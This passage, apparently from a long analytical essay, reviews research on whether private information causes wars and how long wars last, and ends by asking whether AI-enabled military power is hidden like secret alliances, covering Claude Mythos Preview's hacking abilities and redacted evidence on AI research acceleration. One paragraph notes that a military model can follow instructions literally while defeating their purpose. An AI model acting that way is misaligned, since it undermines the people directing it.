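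Quek varied how unsure A was about B without making B any tougher. The experiment is a fair test of whether doubt alone leads to war, but it can't show what happens when a state is tougher than its rival thinks. The doubt was also about costs, not military strength, and Quek limits the conclusion to costs that are not "catastrophic".

Without enforcement, private information could make almost no difference. B could expect 3 points by fighting at once and only 1 or 2 by waiting, so it should have fought whatever A knew about its costs.

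Even with enforcement, the estimate is imprecise. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −6 to 18. An increase in the odds as large as the one Bas and Schub found for secret allies would raise the rate of war from 17 to 25 percent, and that 8-point increase is well inside the interval. The average number of wars per player over five rounds rose from 0.83 to 1.23, in the direction the theory predicts, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.085).

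The rules of Quek's game also make the commitment problem more likely to cause war. B earns nothing from the first agreement, so A can't make up for its future demands with a large concession now, as it can in Fearon's model. Even if power had shifted less, so that war in the second stage split the prize 6 to 4 instead of 7 to 3, B should still have fought at once. The experiment is good evidence that a commitment problem can cause war, but it doesn't establish that commitment problems cause more wars than private information does.

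### How players read their opponents

Players in this game couldn't bluff or prove how tough they were, so the game leaves out the incentive to misrepresent, which is the second half of the informational explanation. In other experiments, Quek let players pay to send a threat, and found that senders behaved as the theory predicts but receivers did not.

*Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang, 2010) helps explain why receivers might respond weakly. In the experiment, 96 students played a crisis game. Player 1 chose whether to challenge Player 2, who could resist or give in. If Player 2 resisted, Player 1 had to fight or back down. Each player had a private value for fighting, which averaged zero across all players. After each move, players guessed their opponent's value and earned more for accurate guesses.

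Player 1 lost 0.1 points by backing down in some sessions and 0.3 in others. When the loss is 0.1, every Player 1 should issue a challenge and hope that Player 2 gives in. Player 2 then learns nothing from a challenge, so Player 2's guess should stay at zero. When the loss is 0.3, players who would rather not fight should stay out, so a challenge should raise the guess to 0.94.

The average guess was 0.58 when backing down cost less and 0.77 when it cost more. Players did take a challenge more seriously in the second case, but the difference was only a fifth of what the theory predicts. The guess of 0.58 looks too high, though it would be sensible if some reluctant players had also stayed out of the game when backing down cost less. Tingley and Wang found no significant support for a similar prediction about what Player 1 learns when Player 2 resists.

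Slow learning can lead to a war that a warning should have prevented. Suppose A in the first section's example thinks there is a 0.8 probability that B is weak. B then sends a costly message that a strong B always sends and a weak B sends one time in eight. The message should lower A's estimate to one-third, which is below the 0.4 threshold at which A switches from the low offer to the generous one. If A lowers its estimate only half as far, to 0.57, it still makes the low offer and a strong B fights.

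Governments may also miss messages because they receive so many. Katagiri and Min used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare what was said and done with how the White House judged it. Military and other material actions changed American perceptions more than any diplomatic message. But private messages, which should be easy to fake because a bluffer loses nothing by sending them, conveyed more precise information than public statements. Tingley and Walter report laboratory evidence that talk may matter even when bluffing carries no penalty, so Quek's players might have fought at different rates if they had been able to talk.

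### Small stakes and particular rules

In Quek's experiment, a war cost each player 2 points, or one dollar if the computer later chose that round for payment, as it did for 9 of the 17 rounds. Quek argues that larger stakes would make people calculate more carefully, so a commitment problem may have a greater effect in real crises. That is plausible, but larger stakes could also make people more cautious, and an experiment with small sums can't show which effect is stronger.

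The rules of the game are a bigger concern, because changing who decides can change the result. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) ran a bluffing game in which the first player was equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that player knew which. A strong player should always fight, a weak one should sometimes bluff, and the second player should sometimes call the bluff. Individuals played some of the games and teams of five played others. Some teams decided by majority vote, while others fought unless all five members voted against it.

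The voting rule affects how often a team fights, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion. If each member votes to fight 30 percent of the time, a team that decides by majority will fight about 16 percent of the time, and a team that needs unanimity for peace will fight about 83 percent of the time. In the experiment, members could adjust their votes to the rule, but the two kinds of team still behaved significantly differently.

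The standard equilibrium, the kind of solution Fearon and Quek use, predicted behaviour less accurately than assuming that weak players and their opponents tossed a coin. Teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to what their opponents were doing, but the results of their games were no closer to the equilibrium. Rates of war in games between individual students are therefore a poor guide to how often governments, which decide in groups, would fight.

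### When is certainty dangerous?

Realists typically expect national security officials to assess uncertainty without bias, while political psychologists often expect them to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes this disagreement in its study of overconfidence among 2,000 officials.

In *Certainty and War*, Schub (2016) calls this second tendency overprecision. The next table shows how it can make certainty dangerous. It is based on the assumptions that each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, that A makes one offer, and that every probability of winning within a given range is equally likely.

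| B's chance of winning, as A sees it | B's chance of winning, on the evidence | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.42 | 43% |

A is equally certain in the last two rows. There is no war when the evidence justifies that certainty, because A knows what B will accept. Otherwise, A offers too little to the stronger opponents it has wrongly ruled out. But overprecision can also make war less likely. Suppose the evidence put B's chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If A knew this, it would risk offering only 0.3 and fight 67 percent of the time. If A wrongly believed in the narrow range, it would offer 0.42 and fight 47 percent of the time.

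To test the argument, Schub collected private memos and meeting transcripts from 44 occasions between 1953 and 1977 when the United States could have used force, and scored about 850 texts by how often they contained words expressing doubt. Advice that sounded more certain was associated with a lower chance of conflict when State Department officials took a large part in the discussions, and a higher chance when they took a small part. Whether the president had combat experience made a similar difference. Both results were statistically significant after Schub accounted for the adversary's capabilities, type of government, distance and other factors.

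### Why diplomats sound less sure

In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) expects diplomats to make a difference because they specialize in an adversary's politics, which is harder to observe than its army. He examined this with a larger collection of 5,404 statements by 176 people, from 61 occasions under presidents from Eisenhower to Carter. He measured uncertainty with a list of 96 words, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". He classified 475 passages by hand as political or military and used them to train a program to sort the rest.

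State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did, and slightly more of their words expressed uncertainty (5.6 percent, compared with 5.0 percent). The 95 percent interval for the relative difference runs from about 1 to 23 percent. The relative gap was wider, at 38 percent, between diplomats discussing politics and military advisers discussing military matters. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, Defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island, while a senior State Department official warned President Johnson that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

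Diplomats seem to have brought more doubt to the discussion without much more opposition to force, so leaving them out probably did not remove the main voices against war. Schub compared the policies that civilian officials from the State and Defense departments recommended and found no substantive difference in nearly half the cases. Defense took the more aggressive position in 30 percent and State in 25 percent.

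But the outcome in the 2022 article is the advice presidents received, not whether they used force. The evidence that unjustified certainty leads to war comes from the 44 crises and from case studies. President Kennedy relied on confident CIA estimates about a popular uprising in Cuba before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and President Bush relied on confident Pentagon estimates about stability in Iraq after Saddam Hussein in 2003. Bush reportedly wondered why Iraqis in Basra weren't cheering the arrival of coalition troops. According to Schub, the advisers whom each president had sidelined were less certain even before the fighting began. Schub's book *Wars of ignorance* (2025) argues that leaders consistently silence their diplomats, and Rutgers' *Robert Schub Publishes Wars of Ignorance* (2025) lists Laos as another case.

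### Did unjustified certainty cause the conflicts?

The main difficulty is that presidents choose whom to consult. A president who has already decided to attack may stop inviting diplomats who raise awkward questions, and the remaining advisers may sound certain because the decision has been made. Certainty would then accompany conflict without causing it. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), including Schub, note in their chapter *The Role of Advisors* that leaders set up their decision-making to control how much influence advisers have. The finding that diplomats are no more dovish weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a president may not want to hear doubts even from someone who supports an attack.

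In the statistical test, Schub infers from who took part in the discussion whether certainty was justified, rather than checking each estimate against the evidence available at the time. Measuring certainty by counting words adds another source of error, because an adviser who wants the president to act has a reason to sound surer than he is. And 44 crises is a small sample for testing whether the effect of certainty depends on something else.

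American documents can't show whether both sides in a crisis were optimistic, because that also requires the opponent's estimate. The United States was also much stronger than most of the states it considered attacking, so its mistakes may be a poor guide to crises between equals.

Most importantly for the informational explanation, the errors Schub describes don't depend on a rival's secrets. Castro may have known better than the CIA how many Cubans would rise against him, but Kennedy could have given more weight to the State Department's doubts, which were available in Washington. These cases are closer to the refusal to face facts that Blainey described than to Fearon's private information. If Schub is right, two governments can disagree dangerously about a war even when each could have learned from its own officials whatever the other was hiding.

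## Does the length of disputes and wars fit the informational explanation?

The length of wars only partly fits the informational explanation. Most wars are short, as one would expect if fighting quickly corrects mistakes about strength. But a few long and intense wars cause most of the deaths, and mistakes that a battle can correct don't explain why those wars went on for years.

Fighting reveals strength that governments can exaggerate in negotiations. Wars should therefore last longer when the two sides have more to learn, and should become easier to settle as battlefield results accumulate. Heavy fighting should also end wars sooner, because both sides learn faster. The war between Prussia and Austria in 1866 followed this pattern. The Battle of Königgrätz showed which side was stronger, and the war was over less than two months after it began.

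Testing the informational explanation requires looking at *when* wars end, because the mere fact that a war ended is not evidence for it. *Explaining War Termination* (Chan 2003), a comparison of 23 wars between 1945 and 1992, describes wars as ending once both sides expect to do better by stopping. That is true of almost any war that ends in an agreement, whatever caused the war.

### How duration models work

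Researchers usually study the length of wars with duration models, which estimate the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next month or at the next battle, called the hazard. Suppose 100 wars begin, 60 because of private information and 40 because of a commitment problem. In the first group, the two sides learn about each other by fighting, and the monthly hazard rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and finally 90 percent. In the second group, the two sides have nothing useful to learn, and the hazard stays at 5 percent.

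| Month | Informational wars in progress | Commitment wars in progress | Wars ending this month | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 54 | 38 | 18 | 20% |
| 3 | 38 | 36 | 21 | 28% |
| 4 | 19 | 34 | 15 | 28% |
| 5 | 6 | 33 | 7 | 18% |
| 6 | 1 | 31 | 2 | 7% |

The overall hazard rises and then falls, although no war in the example becomes harder to settle. It falls because the informational wars end first, leaving mostly the others. A researcher who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the warring sides stop learning from the fighting after the fourth month.

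Duration models also deal with censoring, which occurs when a war is still going on when the data end, so researchers know only its minimum length. If the data in the example stopped after three months, 53 wars would be unfinished. Leaving them out would make the average war seem to last little more than two months. A duration model includes them and treats each as having lasted at least three months.

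### Do evenly matched states fight for longer?

Slantchev (2003), in *How Initiators End Their Wars?*, applied a duration model to 104 interstate wars and published the finished study the following year. The wars lasted 14 months on average, but half were over within 5.6 months. Slantchev assumed that states are most uncertain when their armies are about the same size, and measured this as

military parity = 1 − |M₁ − M₂| / (M₁ + M₂),

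where M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of soldiers. Equal armies score 1, and an army facing one three times as large scores 0.5.

The coefficient for military parity is 1.17, with a standard error of 0.54. In this type of model, raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which a war's expected length changes, so a war between equal armies should last about 1.8 times as long as a war in which one army is three times the size of the other. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.0 times.

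Slantchev also measured parity in reserves, meaning the populations each side could draw on. Its coefficient has the opposite sign from the one predicted (−0.68, standard error 0.53) and is not statistically significant, even though uncertainty about reserves should matter a good deal in a long war. So only one of the two measures of uncertainty supports the prediction.

Parity is a doubtful measure of ignorance, as an earlier section explained. It could also prolong wars by making them hard to win. Suppose a war ends when one side is five battles ahead, and both sides know the odds exactly. If each side has an even chance in every battle, the war takes 25 battles on average. If one side has a three-in-four chance in every battle, it takes about 10. The even war lasts about two and a half times as long, even though neither side has anything to learn about the odds.

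How wars end could help separate these explanations. Parity should mainly delay conquest if it makes wars hard to win, but should delay negotiated settlements if it reflects ignorance. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) classified 28 of 103 wars since the Napoleonic era as ending in conquest and the rest in settlement. Even this distinction would not completely separate the explanations, because states settle partly to avoid being conquered.

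Slantchev also found that the longer a war was expected to last, the worse the result for the side that started it. He suggests that the initiator gradually learns its opponent is tougher than it thought, and offers the opponent better terms. But an initiator also attacks when it is best prepared, so its advantage would shrink as its opponent mobilized even if neither side had been mistaken.

### Do battles bring wars to an end?

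Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, analyzed individual battles instead of whole wars. The data came from a US Army collection and covered 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents, in wars from 1904 to 1982. For each battle, Ramsay checked whether it was the last one between that pair. He used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle as a measure of how much they could have learned.

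Ramsay drew different predictions from the two branches of the informational explanation. If states learn about strength from battles, the chance of peace should keep rising as battle days accumulate. If they learn about resolve, the chance should rise at first, as bluffing states drop out, and then fall, because only determined opponents are left.

The chance of peace rose for the first 30 or 40 battle days and then fell. After 250 to 300 battle days, a war was less likely to end than it had been at its first battle. Among the very longest wars, the chance rose steeply again, probably because of exhaustion. Ramsay concluded that private information may explain the early part of a war, but that long wars have other causes. Ramsay also concluded that the pattern is evidence against theories in which states fight because they disagree about who would win.

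The last part of that conclusion goes too far. Even if the informational wars in the table above were all about strength, the overall hazard would still rise and fall as Ramsay describes. The pattern is evidence that the data mix wars of different kinds, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the short ones were about strength or resolve.

The results also rest on few cases. Ramsay's method estimates the shape of each curve from the data instead of assuming one in advance, which takes a lot of data. The main model has the equivalent of about 22 coefficients and only 35 endings to estimate them from. When Ramsay allowed for differences between wars and between decades, the curve for battle days kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

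Ramsay found that wars were especially likely to end when the two sides had equal CINC scores, which seems to contradict Slantchev's finding. But Ramsay's result has the same problem. The pattern disappeared in the model that allowed for differences between wars and decades, so it is weak evidence against the idea that evenly matched sides fight for longer.

Surprising battles made less difference to whether a war ended than one might expect. When losses differed most from the previous trend, the estimated chance that a battle would be the last rose from about 8 to 25 percent, but the data were also compatible with no effect. A war was less likely to end when the side that started it had been winning, which makes sense if a winner raises its demands as fast as the loser lowers its own.

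A later study with much broader coverage, Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), estimated when each participant's battle deaths occurred in all the interstate wars recorded by the Correlates of War Project. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and states were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had deteriorated. A short burst of intense fighting made no such difference. These findings support the informational explanation better than Ramsay's do, because a government that reasons well should give more weight to a long record of fighting than to one bad month.

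Losing men and territory can also lead a side to make concessions because it is weaker, even if neither side has learned anything new. Ramsay tried to measure this pressure by comparing the two sides' casualty rates. A larger imbalance was associated with a slightly higher chance of peace, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### New leaders and old information

*Learning from the Battlefield* also reports that new leaders with no political ties to the person who started the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. This pattern was strongest in autocracies.

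Weisiger treats the replacement of a leader as one way a state learns. But a new leader sees much the same battle reports as the old one. If the old leader kept fighting and the new one stops, they probably differ in what they stand to lose by admitting defeat, or in how willing they are to face facts. Neither difference is private information in Fearon's sense, although battlefield results may have brought the new leader to power.

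In March 1848 King Charles Albert of Sardinia declared war on Austria. His army won some early victories but then lost repeatedly. He went into exile, and Victor Emmanuel took the throne on 23 March 1849, opened talks on the 26th and had an armistice by the 30th. These were the only negotiations of the war. Victor Emmanuel was Charles Albert's son, so a new leader doesn't always need to be an outsider to make peace.

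### Talking while fighting

*Quantifying Two Centuries of War* (Min 2025) describes data on 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. The data cover 1,708 battles and 189 periods of negotiation, recorded day by day. The states were negotiating on 17 percent of the days they were at war, but only 26 percent of the negotiations ended a war. Talks that the opponents sought themselves succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for talks that began under pressure from outsiders.

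In another chapter of the same book, *Talking to Fight*, Min reports that negotiations were more likely to be sincere when recent battles clearly favoured one side. This fits the prediction that wars end once results are clear.

In the chapter, Min also compared the 60 days before each failed negotiation with the 60 days after it, and found that battles shifted in favour of the state that had been attacked. Their results also moved closer to what one would predict from the two sides' CINC scores. Min argues that states use talks to gain time to mobilize. If so, some wars last longer because a government is stalling, and their length is a poor measure of how much the two sides had to learn.

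Many wars ended with results that CINC scores would not have suggested. On the last day of a war, the initiator's share of battle victories differed from its share of the two sides' capabilities by an average of 0.32. Hidden strength could account for a gap of that size, but so could the way Min calculates it. For example, the Saudi-Yemeni War of 1934 has only one battle in the data, so the initiator's share of victories must be zero or one. If two sides have equal capabilities and fight one decisive battle, the gap will be 0.5 whoever wins.

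### How learning can prolong a war

A war may become harder to settle before it becomes easier, even if states learn from every battle. In the first section's example from Fey, one piece of bad news raised the risk of war. Fey proves that this happens whenever the two sides' combined costs of fighting are less than a quarter of the prize's value.

More information does not quickly solve the problem. Suppose the combined costs of war are 0.1 and the state making the offer initially treats every probability of victory as equally likely. Without further information, its offer has a 90 percent risk of leading to war. It then sees the results of five skirmishes, which do not affect its real chance of winning.

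| Skirmishes won, out of five | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 61% |

Each row is equally likely in advance, so five skirmishes have a one-in-three chance of leaving the risk clearly higher than before. If the losses from fighting were small enough, any result short of five victories would raise the risk. The risk is sure to approach zero only when the number of skirmishes becomes very large.

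The result also holds when battles affect who wins the war as well as revealing information. If a lost battle cuts the loser's chance of winning the war by a fifth, bad news still raises the risk as long as combined costs are below 0.16. Letting the state make an offer before the first battle doesn't help either. In Fey's model, the state knows that only a weak opponent would accept early, so it demands too much and every opponent turns the offer down.

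A falling hazard like the one Ramsay found is therefore possible even among states that reason perfectly and are learning about strength. But Fey's proof doesn't account for every result that fails to support the informational explanation. Averaged over the six rows, the risk in this example falls from 90 to about 84 percent, so a study of enough wars should still find that information lowers the risk a little.

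### The longest and deadliest wars

Weisiger divided wars by whether they lasted more than a year and by how quickly deaths accumulated.

| | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% |

The last group is the difficult one for the informational explanation. Two states might take years to learn about each other in a war with little fighting, but it is much harder to see what Iran and Iraq still had to learn about each other's strength in the eighth year of a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

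Weisiger argues that commitment problems cause most of these wars. A state that fights because it fears decline will not stop when it learns how strong its enemy is, since the decline is still coming. It needs a victory large enough to prevent that decline. To test this, Weisiger used CINC scores to measure how much the two sides' relative power had changed in the ten years before each war. In the median war, one side's power relative to the other had fallen by 24 percent.

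Wars that followed larger shifts were substantially longer, deadlier and more expensive. They were also more likely to end in conquest, as expected if a declining state refuses to settle and takes military risks instead. Among the remaining wars, more intense fighting was associated with quicker settlement, as the informational explanation predicts.

The measure of decline is imperfect, as Weisiger acknowledges. It misses Britain's fear before the Crimean War that Russia would take Constantinople, because the shift in power had not yet happened. It also gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although there is no clear evidence that anyone in that war feared decline.

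A rapid change in power could also cause ignorance, because it makes old knowledge out of date. After Iran's revolution and the purge of its army in 1979, Iraq had good reason to think that Iran was temporarily weak, but it also knew less about how well Iranian forces would fight. The association between prewar shifts and long wars could come from either problem. How these wars ended favours Weisiger's reading, though, because years of heavy fighting should have shown each side what it didn't know and led to a settlement.

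The finding about intensity is less convincing. Weisiger defines intensity as the rate at which battle deaths accumulate, so it depends on the length of the war. If two wars each kill 12,000 soldiers, one in three months and the other in twelve, the shorter war is four times as intense. Some of the link between intense fighting and quick settlement could come from this arithmetic. The monthly figures in *Learning from the Battlefield* reduce the problem, and in that study short bursts of intensity did not lead to peace.

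*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) studies the deadliest wars using annual death figures for civil and interstate wars since 1946. In these data, wars become very large because fighting intensifies over time, and models without this escalation don't produce wars as large as the real ones. This fits poorly with the idea that fighting steadily brings the two sides' expectations together. But escalation doesn't explain why leaders let a war grow, so it is compatible with a commitment problem, the arrival of new participants, or a government that keeps expecting one more effort to succeed.

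### Are disputes short because states learn quickly?

Militarized disputes are usually much shorter than wars. One reason, according to the informational explanation, is that a threat or show of force can reveal a state's resolve within days, and the other side can then back down or make a better offer before anyone fights.

However, the length of a dispute depends heavily on how researchers record it. Many disputes last one day because they consist of a single incident, such as the seizure of a fishing boat. The Correlates of War Project treats a dispute as over once six months have passed without another incident. Two border clashes in January and May therefore count as one dispute of about four months, but if the second clash comes in September, they count as two one-day disputes.

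Any duration model fitted to these dates has the same weakness. Neighbours with a long, heavily patrolled border have frequent incidents, which coders join into long disputes. A researcher could conclude that these states take longer to learn about each other, when they only meet more often. The model also treats a dispute that ended in a bargain the same as one that both governments stopped pursuing, although only the first ended in the agreement that learning is supposed to make possible.

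The brevity of disputes is therefore compatible with the informational explanation but is hardly evidence for it. A more useful test would be whether, among disputes that ended in an explicit agreement, those in which one side had a secret ally took longer to settle.

### Can the length of a war show why it began?

Wars are a selected sample of the disputes that could have led to war. Ramsay correctly points out that this doesn't matter for explaining how existing wars end, but it matters a great deal for explaining why they began. A weak state that expects to lose quickly will usually give in without fighting, so the unequal wars that do occur include many in which the weaker side had reason to think it could hold out. That would raise the average length of unequal wars and hide some of the effect of parity. On the other hand, evenly matched states that foresee a long war may fight only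 when the stakes are unusually high, and their wars would then be long because of the stakes.

The definition of war also removes cases. Researchers generally count a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. If two states discover their mistake after a few hundred deaths and settle, the conflict appears in the data as a dispute. The conflicts in which states learned fastest from fighting are therefore the most likely to be missing from studies of war length.

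The reason for continuing a war can also differ from the reason for starting it. Weisiger describes wars in which a state attacks because it fears decline. Its victim, which had no hostile plans, concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and so refuses any settlement that leaves the attacker's government in place. Something similar could happen after an attack based on a mistake about strength. The first battles would correct the mistake, but the war would continue because neither side trusted the other to keep an agreement anymore.

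A long and intense war is therefore good evidence that something besides ignorance kept it going, but ignorance may still have helped start it. A short war is even weaker evidence about how it began. The battle of Königgrätz decided the war of 1866 quickly enough to fit the informational explanation, but Prussia also had a reason to attack that summer that was unrelated to ignorance, since its alliance with Italy was about to expire.

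## Is AI-enabled military power hidden in the way secret alliances were?

AI-enabled military power is only partly hidden in the way secret alliances were. A government with a secret ally in 1890 knew what the ally had promised, while its rival might not know that the treaty existed. In late 2026, rivals can see much of the computing power behind a country's AI and read about its best-known systems. They know far less about how well those systems would work in a war, but often the owners don't know that either.

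Secret alliances were a usable measure of hidden strength because the holder knew about the strength and its rival didn't, and because the holder had a reason to conceal it and expected to be able to use it in a war. AI-enabled military power fits the first of these conditions least well.

### A model that Anthropic announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. To reduce the risk of misuse, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that policymakers should treat the model as a national security risk.

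Everyone therefore knew the model existed, but most people could not examine it. This is more like a public treaty with secret clauses than a secret alliance, because a rival knew there was a threat but had to guess its size.

Outsiders could estimate a model's cyber capabilities fairly well within about two months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public tests, which mostly measured how well models could exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

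Until then, some observers had thought the two models were about equal. Some had relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large gap could not show up. A rival that trusted those comparisons would have underestimated Mythos Preview for only weeks, whereas a secret treaty could mislead a rival for decades.

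Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

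Outsiders could study Mythos Preview only because its maker chose to announce it. A government that built such a model for its own intelligence service would have no reason to publish anything, so Epoch AI would have nothing to measure. Historians have the same problem with secret treaties that never came to light.

### How fast is the research going?

Anthropic has revealed less about how quickly AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR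 publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A British parliamentary committee asked to see the redacted material, and Anthropic refused. In a letter to the committee's chair, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

The public and private versions of an Anthropic report show the gap between what the public and the company knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as giving a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the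 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

The gap is small for a secret. If the true figure was 2 and a rival took the public wording to mean 1.8, then after a year the rival would underestimate Anthropic's progress by about ten weeks of work at the old pace. Estimates from people who saw the evidence ranged from 1.3 to 3, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at the old pace over the same year. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

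The speed of research also mainly affects future strength, so it matters more for preventive war than for mutual optimism about a war fought today.

It also matters that a company holds the secret. In the bargaining model, hidden strength leads to war because the government making demands knows about it. If a company also keeps its best evidence from its own government, that government can't use the evidence to decide to hold out for better terms.

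### What a rival can see

Data centers are large and use a great deal of power, and chip makers report their sales, so a country's AI computing capacity is partly visible to outsiders. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. They propose tracking the rate at which each country can produce useful AI output, which they call "National Inference Compute", and how long it would take to redirect that capacity in an emergency.

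Such figures would be the AI equivalent of the CINC score and, like it, would leave out what a state has learned to do with its resources. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that an analyst can count and compare ships, tanks and warheads, but can do little more with a rival's AI than estimate its data center capacity. Experts disagree about whether tests measure models accurately, and no test shows how a score would translate to performance in battle.

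Public test scores still narrow a rival's estimate of what a country's hidden AI can do. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so a rival can infer something about a hidden skill from a visible one. A rival can also download and examine in detail models that are some months behind the best restricted ones. It then knows the minimum a leading country can do and can extrapolate from there.

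The scores can also understate a model's abilities, because a model given more computing power to reason through a problem may solve tasks it otherwise fails. A rival that tests a model with modest computing power could underestimate what a state with five million chips could do with it.

But rivals have good reason to allow for hidden progress. Anthropic's public risk report mentions an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. A foreign government that knows leading companies keep stronger models in reserve is like a foreign minister in 1890 who assumes that other countries have secret treaties. Only a lead larger than the one it already suspects will make the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up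 to more than one.

### Reasons to hide it and reasons to boast

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to limit misuse, and told METR that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". These decisions are good evidence that an owner can keep such things from outsiders, but weak evidence about whether a state would want to hide them from an enemy, because neither was an attempt to gain an advantage in a crisis.

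A state would have a strong reason to hide its hacking ability, because if it proves that ability by revealing a flaw in a rival's network, the rival will repair the flaw. Japan faced the same difficulty in 1904, when proving its strength would have meant giving away its war plan. A state can still demonstrate its general skill on somebody else's software, much as Anthropic did, without revealing which flaws it has found in a rival's systems.

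A lead in AI may be more dangerous to reveal than a secret ally. According to AI Frontiers, Germany fought the British fleet to a draw in 1916 after launching only 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain between 1908 and 1912. Policymakers, by contrast, seem to treat second place in AI as a total loss. A state that reveals a large lead might therefore frighten its rival into acting, whereas revealing an ally would have got it a better offer from that rival.

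Companies and armed forces also have strong incentives to exaggerate, because companies want customers and armed forces want money. American officials in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but neither existed. Sceptics accused Anthropic of hype in April, as one would expect when a claim of strength is unproven. Independent testing by the British government's AI Security Institute made the claim more believable. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up on earlier models. States have no comparable way to have a neutral party test their military AI, and might not trust one.

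### Does the owner know how strong it is?

A government knows the terms of its own secret treaties, whereas an AI system's performance in a future war is uncertain even to the government that uses it. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), written by a study group at Harvard, explains that models often fail when real data differ from the data they learned from. A model can also follow its instructions literally but defeat their purpose, for instance by choosing targets with many enemy soldiers over targets that matter more. The group considers existing methods of testing weapons inadequate for AI. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) likewise warns of unpredictable outputs in unfamiliar situations, which are common in war.

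Even testers with direct access to Mythos Preview could not measure its abilities precisely. In one of the British institute's simulated networks, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed every time. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Quinn, writing in the technology press, reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, which would matter most in a war between major powers.

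This kind of doubt changes the calculation behind mutual optimism. Suppose states A and B each have visible strength of 0.10, and an AI system adds 0.05 to its owner's strength if it works. A state's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, as in Bas and Schub's measure.

| What the two governments believe | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a system and is sure it works; A doesn't know about it | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
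| B has a system and gives it an even chance of working; A doesn't know about it | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| B has a system; both know about it and give it an even chance | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Both have systems; each is sure of its own and gives the other's an even chance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

The first row describes a secret alliance. The third row is closer to AI in 2026, and in it the private information has become uncertainty about the outcome of a war. Bas and Schub found fewer disputes when that outcome was more uncertain. But they studied uncertainty about which countries would join, and nobody has tested whether uncertainty about weapons makes states equally cautious.

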